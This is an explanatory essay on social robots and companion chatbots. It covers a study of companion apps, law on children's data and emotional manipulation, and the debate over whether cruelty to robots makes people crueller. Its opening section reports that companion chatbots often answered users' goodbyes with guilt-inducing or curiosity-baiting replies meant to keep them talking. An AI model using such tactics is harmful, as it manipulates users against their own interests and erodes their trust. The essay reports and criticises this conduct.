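The best evidence of manipulation comes from apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of six popular apps. About 40% of the time, the chatbot replied with a tactic that could keep the user in the conversation, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One of the six apps never did this, so companion apps don't need such tactics.

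The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The manipulative replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They also became more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, which gives companies some reason to avoid these tactics.

These findings do not transfer directly to robots, because the participants typed to a chatbot that was new to them, while a robot's owner may have lived with it for months. If Darling is right that people react more intensely to physical objects, a robot's plea should be harder to ignore, and Horstmann's experiment also suggests this. But her participants had no long relationship with Nao either, so we don't yet know how well such tactics would work on a child with a beloved toy.

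### What the rules cover

Privacy law deals with part of the problem. In the United States, companies need a parent's consent to collect personal data online from children under 13, including through connected toys. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Apitor, a maker of robot toys, because its app let a Chinese company collect children's locations without that consent. Amended rules, which companies had to follow by April 2026, generally require a parent's separate consent before companies pass a child's data to third parties. Terms like Cayla's, which bundled everything into one agreement, would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

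There are fewer rules on emotional manipulation, and they are newer. The commission also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they make money from users' engagement and how they check for harm to children. The inquiry only gathers information, and none of the seven is mainly a toymaker. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit people's age or disability, but only if they distort behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is likely to. The ban might not cover a robot that talks a lonely man into a few small purchases.

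California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators who know that a user is a minor must also remind that user to take a break at least every three hours. The law defines a companion chatbot by its use of natural language and its ability to sustain a relationship, so it could cover a talking teddy bear but not a Pleo or PARO, which only make animal noises.

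Disclosing that a robot is a machine is a weak remedy if Darling is right that people respond to it emotionally even when they know this. An earlier draft of SB 243 would also have restricted rewards that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed this restriction. The final law requires a chatbot to remind a child to take a break, but does not specifically ban it from begging the child to stay.

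## Does cruelty to robots make people crueller, and should the law forbid it?

The evidence so far doesn't show whether hurting a lifelike robot makes people crueller, gentler or neither. There is too little evidence to justify a law, though a parent needs far less to tell a child to stop kicking a robotic dog. Darling was more willing to consider legal protection in 2012 than in the talk, and critics have mostly responded to her earlier argument.

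### Outlet or training?

In Freethink's *Meet MIT's Kate Darling*, Darling discussed a real-life version of Westworld, the fictional theme park where visitors do whatever they like to lifelike robots. She raised the same question as in the talk, whether violence towards robots gives people an outlet or trains them to be violent, and again said she had no answer.

A well-known experiment with punching bags counts against the outlet idea. In a 2002 study, the psychologist Brad Bushman angered 600 students by harshly criticizing essays they had written. Those who then hit a punching bag while thinking about their critic ended up angrier than students who sat quietly, and they punished the critic with more noise when they got the chance. A punching bag doesn't whimper or struggle, and that difference may matter, but anyone who recommends smashing robots as therapy would have to show that it does.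 The study doesn't confirm the training view either, because it found a few minutes of extra anger rather than a lasting change in character.

### Kant's dog

Darling made her case for protection in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, which she presented at a conference in 2012 and published in a book on robot law in 2016. She considered giving robotic companions limited protection, similar to what animals get from laws against abuse.

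Part of the case was a prediction that people who grow attached to robots may demand laws to protect them. Darling observed that societies tend to protect the animals they relate to. Many Americans object to eating horses but not cows, and support for saving whales rose sharply once people heard recordings of whale song. People may well demand similar protection for robots, but that doesn't give a lawmaker a reason to agree.

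Darling drew on Immanuel Kant, who thought people owed animals nothing directly. In his example, a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work does the dog no wrong, but he damages his own humanity. Kant warned that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Darling's indirect-harm argument extends this to robots. If hurting something lifelike hardens people, and some robots are lifelike enough, then society has a reason to discourage cruelty to those robots for the sake of people and animals. The philosopher Paula Sweeney recounts in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights* (2022) that Darling also pointed to reporting laws in many American states, which recognise that animal abuse and child abuse often occur together.

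The argument does not require robots to feel anything. Flattery (2023), in *The Kant-inspired indirect argument for non-sentient robot rights*, notes that it is meant to work even if robots could never have moral status, meaning interests that count in their own right.

Darling's most persuasive argument was about small children. She wrote that they are often confused about whether robots feel pain, so a child could easily equate kicking a robot with kicking a cat. A parent can deal with this at home, but not when older children "torture" a robot on the playground in front of a child who loves one like it. She thought a law could set a standard for everyone.

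In the paper, Darling wrote that Kant's reasoning "logically extends" to robotic companions. In the talk, she doesn't mention Kant, and she treats the same idea as a question that she says nobody can answer yet. Even in 2012, she didn't simply call for a law. She noted that lawmakers would have to define a "social robot", and that a definition based on social design would leave out the military robots that soldiers mourn. A law would also limit what people could do with their own property, and might discourage investment in robots.

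### What the animal comparison can do

Darling had become more sceptical of the Kantian argument by the time she published her book *The New Breed* (2021). In *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, Selinger (2021) asked her whether robot abuse would lead people to abuse each other. She replied that this was an empirical question without an answer, and that her views might have changed.

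She then said that campaigners had used the same argument in the 1800s. They could not persuade the public to protect animals by law for the animals' own sake, so they claimed that people who were cruel to animals would become cruel to people. According to Darling, they "didn't have a shred of evidence". The claim caught on partly through class prejudice, because people wanted protection from the lower classes, whom they accused of beating their animals. The claim may still be true, but this history is a good reason not to treat its popularity as evidence.

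Darling also writes in the book that blaming a runaway robot for the harm it does is as absurd as blaming a tiger that a negligent zookeeper let escape. She recalls that some psychologists once wrongly feared that attachment to pet dogs would leave people with less warmth for each other. She expects people to pass laws protecting the robots they find appealing and ignore the rest, as they have with animals, but she doesn't recommend this. In *Do we love robots more than animals?*, she writes that robots suffer "no differently from a kitchen blender", and that one of the biggest lessons of our feelings for robots is that we should treat animals much better.

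Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, argue that comparing robots to animals misleads people about how the treatment of robots affects the treatment of humans. They doubt that even violence toward animals leads to violence toward people, since farmers and abattoir workers kill animals for a living without attacking people. But Kant and Darling were worried about cruelty, and someone who kills animals as a job need not be cruel, which weakens the example.

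Their other point is better. If researchers did find that cruelty to humanoid robots made people crueller, lawmakers could restrict what people do to the robots, but they could also restrict how companies design them, for example by banning displays of suffering. A child would find much less to be cruel to in a Pleo that didn't cry. Lawmakers don't have this option with dogs, because nobody can redesign a dog so that it doesn't suffer.

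The philosopher John Danaher accepts that design could help, but doubts that it would be easy. In *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), he points out that people anthropomorphise almost anything that seems to act for itself, as robots do. Without its cry, PARO might also lose much of its appeal to care home residents.

### Sweeney's reply

Sweeney first argues that the link between animal abuse and child abuse doesn't show that cruelty to animals makes people crueller, because a violent man may beat both his dog and his child without either beating causing the other. She is right, so the reporting laws don't support the training view. They can still be sensible laws, since a beaten dog is a good reason to check on the children whatever caused the violence. According to Zuckerman, Darling asked in her 2013 talk at Harvard whether robot abuse might be a similar warning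 sign. It would only have to be correlated with other abuse, so Sweeney's objection doesn't apply. But this wouldn't justify a ban, because stopping someone from hitting robots would remove the warning sign without addressing the underlying problem.

Sweeney then argues that robots are a harder case than animals because people think that a dog yelps because it is in pain and that a robot yelps because someone programmed it to. Kant's warning is plausible for a man who learns to ignore what he takes to be real pain, but someone who kicks a robot isn't ignoring any pain. Sweeney adds that children who see a parent hit a crashed laptop don't conclude that hitting people is acceptable.

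Darling felt uneasy when her Pleo cried, even though she knew how it worked, which is a problem for this step. If cruelty wears down that automatic reaction, knowing the facts may not protect anyone. In *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, Coghlan, Barbosa Neves and Waycott (2019) similarly think that a robot that struggles, tries to flee and seeks help from bystanders could bring out pity or cruelty even in people who know it is a machine. Their view and Sweeney's are both plausible guesses about psychology. Her argument is weakest for small children, who may not have the correct belief.

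Sweeney proposes an alternative to the animal comparison, which she calls fictional dualism. On this view, a social robot is a mechanical object with a fictional character laid over it, and people create most of that character themselves. Someone who pities a Roomba stuck under the sofa is pitying an imagined creature that can't do what it wants. Sweeney compares this to crying at a film and laughing about it minutes later. The effect of stories in the Hexbug study fits her theory fairly well, though the evidence for that effect was weak.

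But a film ends after two hours, while a robot pet may stay in the house for years. A film's audience also doesn't hurt the character. Sweeney doubts that distress over a damaged robot lingers as it would with a living thing. She may be right, but researchers would have to follow robot owners over a long period to find out.

### Video games and boxing

Violent video games are a closer comparison, because the player commits the violence. Sweeney recalls that American newspapers blamed shooting games for several school shootings in the late 1990s and paid much less attention to the gunmen's depression and isolation. She cites research in which adolescents who played computer games, including violent ones, tended to have better mental health and closer families. This is also only a correlation, so it can't show that the games helped them.

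Studies that follow young people over time are more useful. In 2018 Anna Prescott and colleagues combined 24 of them, with more than 17,000 participants, and found that those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive. In 2020 Aaron Drummond and colleagues combined 28 such studies and found a correlation of about 0.06, which they considered too small to matter. It would account for less than half of one per cent of the differences in aggression. Both teams found a small association, and they disagree largely about whether it is important.

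Darling answers that people react more intensely to a physical robot than to images on a screen. Sweeney concedes that kicking a robot is very like kicking a person, whereas pressing buttons in a video game doesn't teach anyone to fire a gun, just as playing Guitar Hero doesn't teach anyone the guitar. But she argues that kicking a robot would still feel different, without warm skin, sweat or blood, and compares fighting a robot to fighting a standard lamp.

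This reply is mostly beside the point, because children already know how to kick, and Darling's concern is whether they become more willing to. On that question, Sweeney says there is no evidence that wrecking robots prepares anyone emotionally to hurt a living thing. That is a fair answer to someone who wants a law now, but it doesn't show that robots are as harmless as games. Darling's point about physical presence doesn't show that robots are worse than games either, because a stronger reaction might make the training more effective, or it might make people stop, as it seems to have done in the Geneva workshop.

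Sweeney's comparison with sport addresses a different worry, that seeing robot abuse could traumatise onlookers. Broadcasters show boxing to millions of people, including children, and the boxers really get hurt. A society that allows this can't consistently ban violence against robots just because some people find it disturbing to watch. This argument seems right, but it doesn't address how the violence affects the person committing it.

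### What researchers have measured

A carry-over effect occurs when someone's dealings with robots change how they treat people or animals. Sweeney cites one experiment as possible evidence that children keep their dealings with machines and people apart. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021), Hiniker, Wang and colleagues had a talking cartoon character teach 22 children, aged five to ten, to say "bungo" whenever it spoke too slowly. The children then talked to a parent and to an unfamiliar researcher, who both slowed their speech on purpose. Sixty-eight per cent said "bungo" to their parent, and 55 per cent did so again at home, but only 18 per cent said it to the researcher.

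The habit of saying the nonsense word carried over easily, and the children were selective about whom they said it to. They mostly said it to their parents warmly, as a joke. The experiment supports Sweeney less than she suggests, but playfully saying a nonsense word is also very different from cruelty.

*AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) provides better evidence that machines can affect how people see each other. In the first experiment, 195 people watched Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it and were then more willing to support harsh treatment of workers, such as replacing factory meals with shakes or housing staff in tiny capsules. Support was low in both groups, averaging 3.04 on a seven-point scale in the dance group and 2.64 in the parkour group.

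Kim and McGill think this happens because people start to judge humans and humanlike machines by the same standard. Since people still think the machine has less of a mind than a person, they come to see humans as more like the machine. A second experiment, with 451 participants, supports this. The dancing robot again led people to see others as less human, but the effect reversed when the researchers described the robot as having superhuman senses such as X-ray vision, which clearly put it in a different category.

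Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, describes the other three main experiments. In the largest, 651 people read about one of three AI programs. The program that responded to emotions made its readers see people as less human, but the other two, including one that was good at medical diagnosis, did not. In another experiment, 331 people read about a company's virtual assistant and could then donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of the company's human staff. They were less likely to donate if the assistant had seemed emotionally skilled.

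The effects were small, and the researchers measured them soon after participants watched a video or read a short text. The experiments don't test Darling's question, because nobody in them was cruel to a machine. But they do make it harder to assume, as Sweeney does, that people's feelings about robots don't affect how they treat each other. If seeing more of a mind in a machine makes people see less of one in each other, a law protecting robots could also do some harm by encouraging people to treat them like living creatures.

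In a 2025 study, Taeshik Gong of Hanyang University in South Korea showed people videos of customers mistreating service robots. According to a sponsored article about the study, Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (2026), whether witnesses copied the rudeness or sympathised with the robot depended on how humanlike it was and how much being moral mattered to their sense of themselves. Gong speculates that customers who get used to abusing robots may start to treat human staff worse.

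None of these researchers measured how people treated an animal or another person after attacking a robot. Researchers should be able to test short-term effects by repeating Bushman's experiment with a Pleo instead of a punching bag, and comparing people who hit it with people who played with it or did nothing. Long-term effects would be much harder to study, because violence has many causes and it would be unethical to make children kick robotic dogs for years. Darling likewise writes in BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* that it is hard to trace a lasting change in behaviour to one exact cause.

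### Disapproval without a law

Sweeney argues that the law should restrict conduct that does no direct harm only when there is good evidence of indirect harm, and that disgust isn't enough. She still thinks people who abuse robots should be open to criticism. She notes that no law stops a parent from teaching a child to sacrifice teddy bears in a series of ceremonies, but it isn't good parenting. She also worries that legal rights for robots would hinder useful machines such as PARO. That depends on the law, since a ban on torturing robots for fun need not affect a care home.

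Darling's recent position is close to this. In the BBC Science Focus article, she thinks it is reasonable to keep robot abuse away from impressionable children until there is more research. For adults, she turns from Kant to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that people who spend most of their free time torturing robots are not living well, because they are not developing any good qualities. Vallor's argument doesn't depend on whether they go on to hurt anyone. It gives people a reason to think less of the hobby or choose a better one, but it is a poor reason to prosecute anyone for it.

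Sweeney limits her conclusion to a world where people generally don't believe that robots feel pain, and says the case for robot rights would need to be reassessed if that changed. Someone who kicked a robot believing it suffered would be much more like Kant's man with his dog, even if the belief were false. The debate about whether machines could have feelings now concerns chatbots as much as robots, and was still unsettled in 2026. Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations in 2025, partly in case the models had welfare to protect, while Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman urged companies not to build AI that seems conscious.
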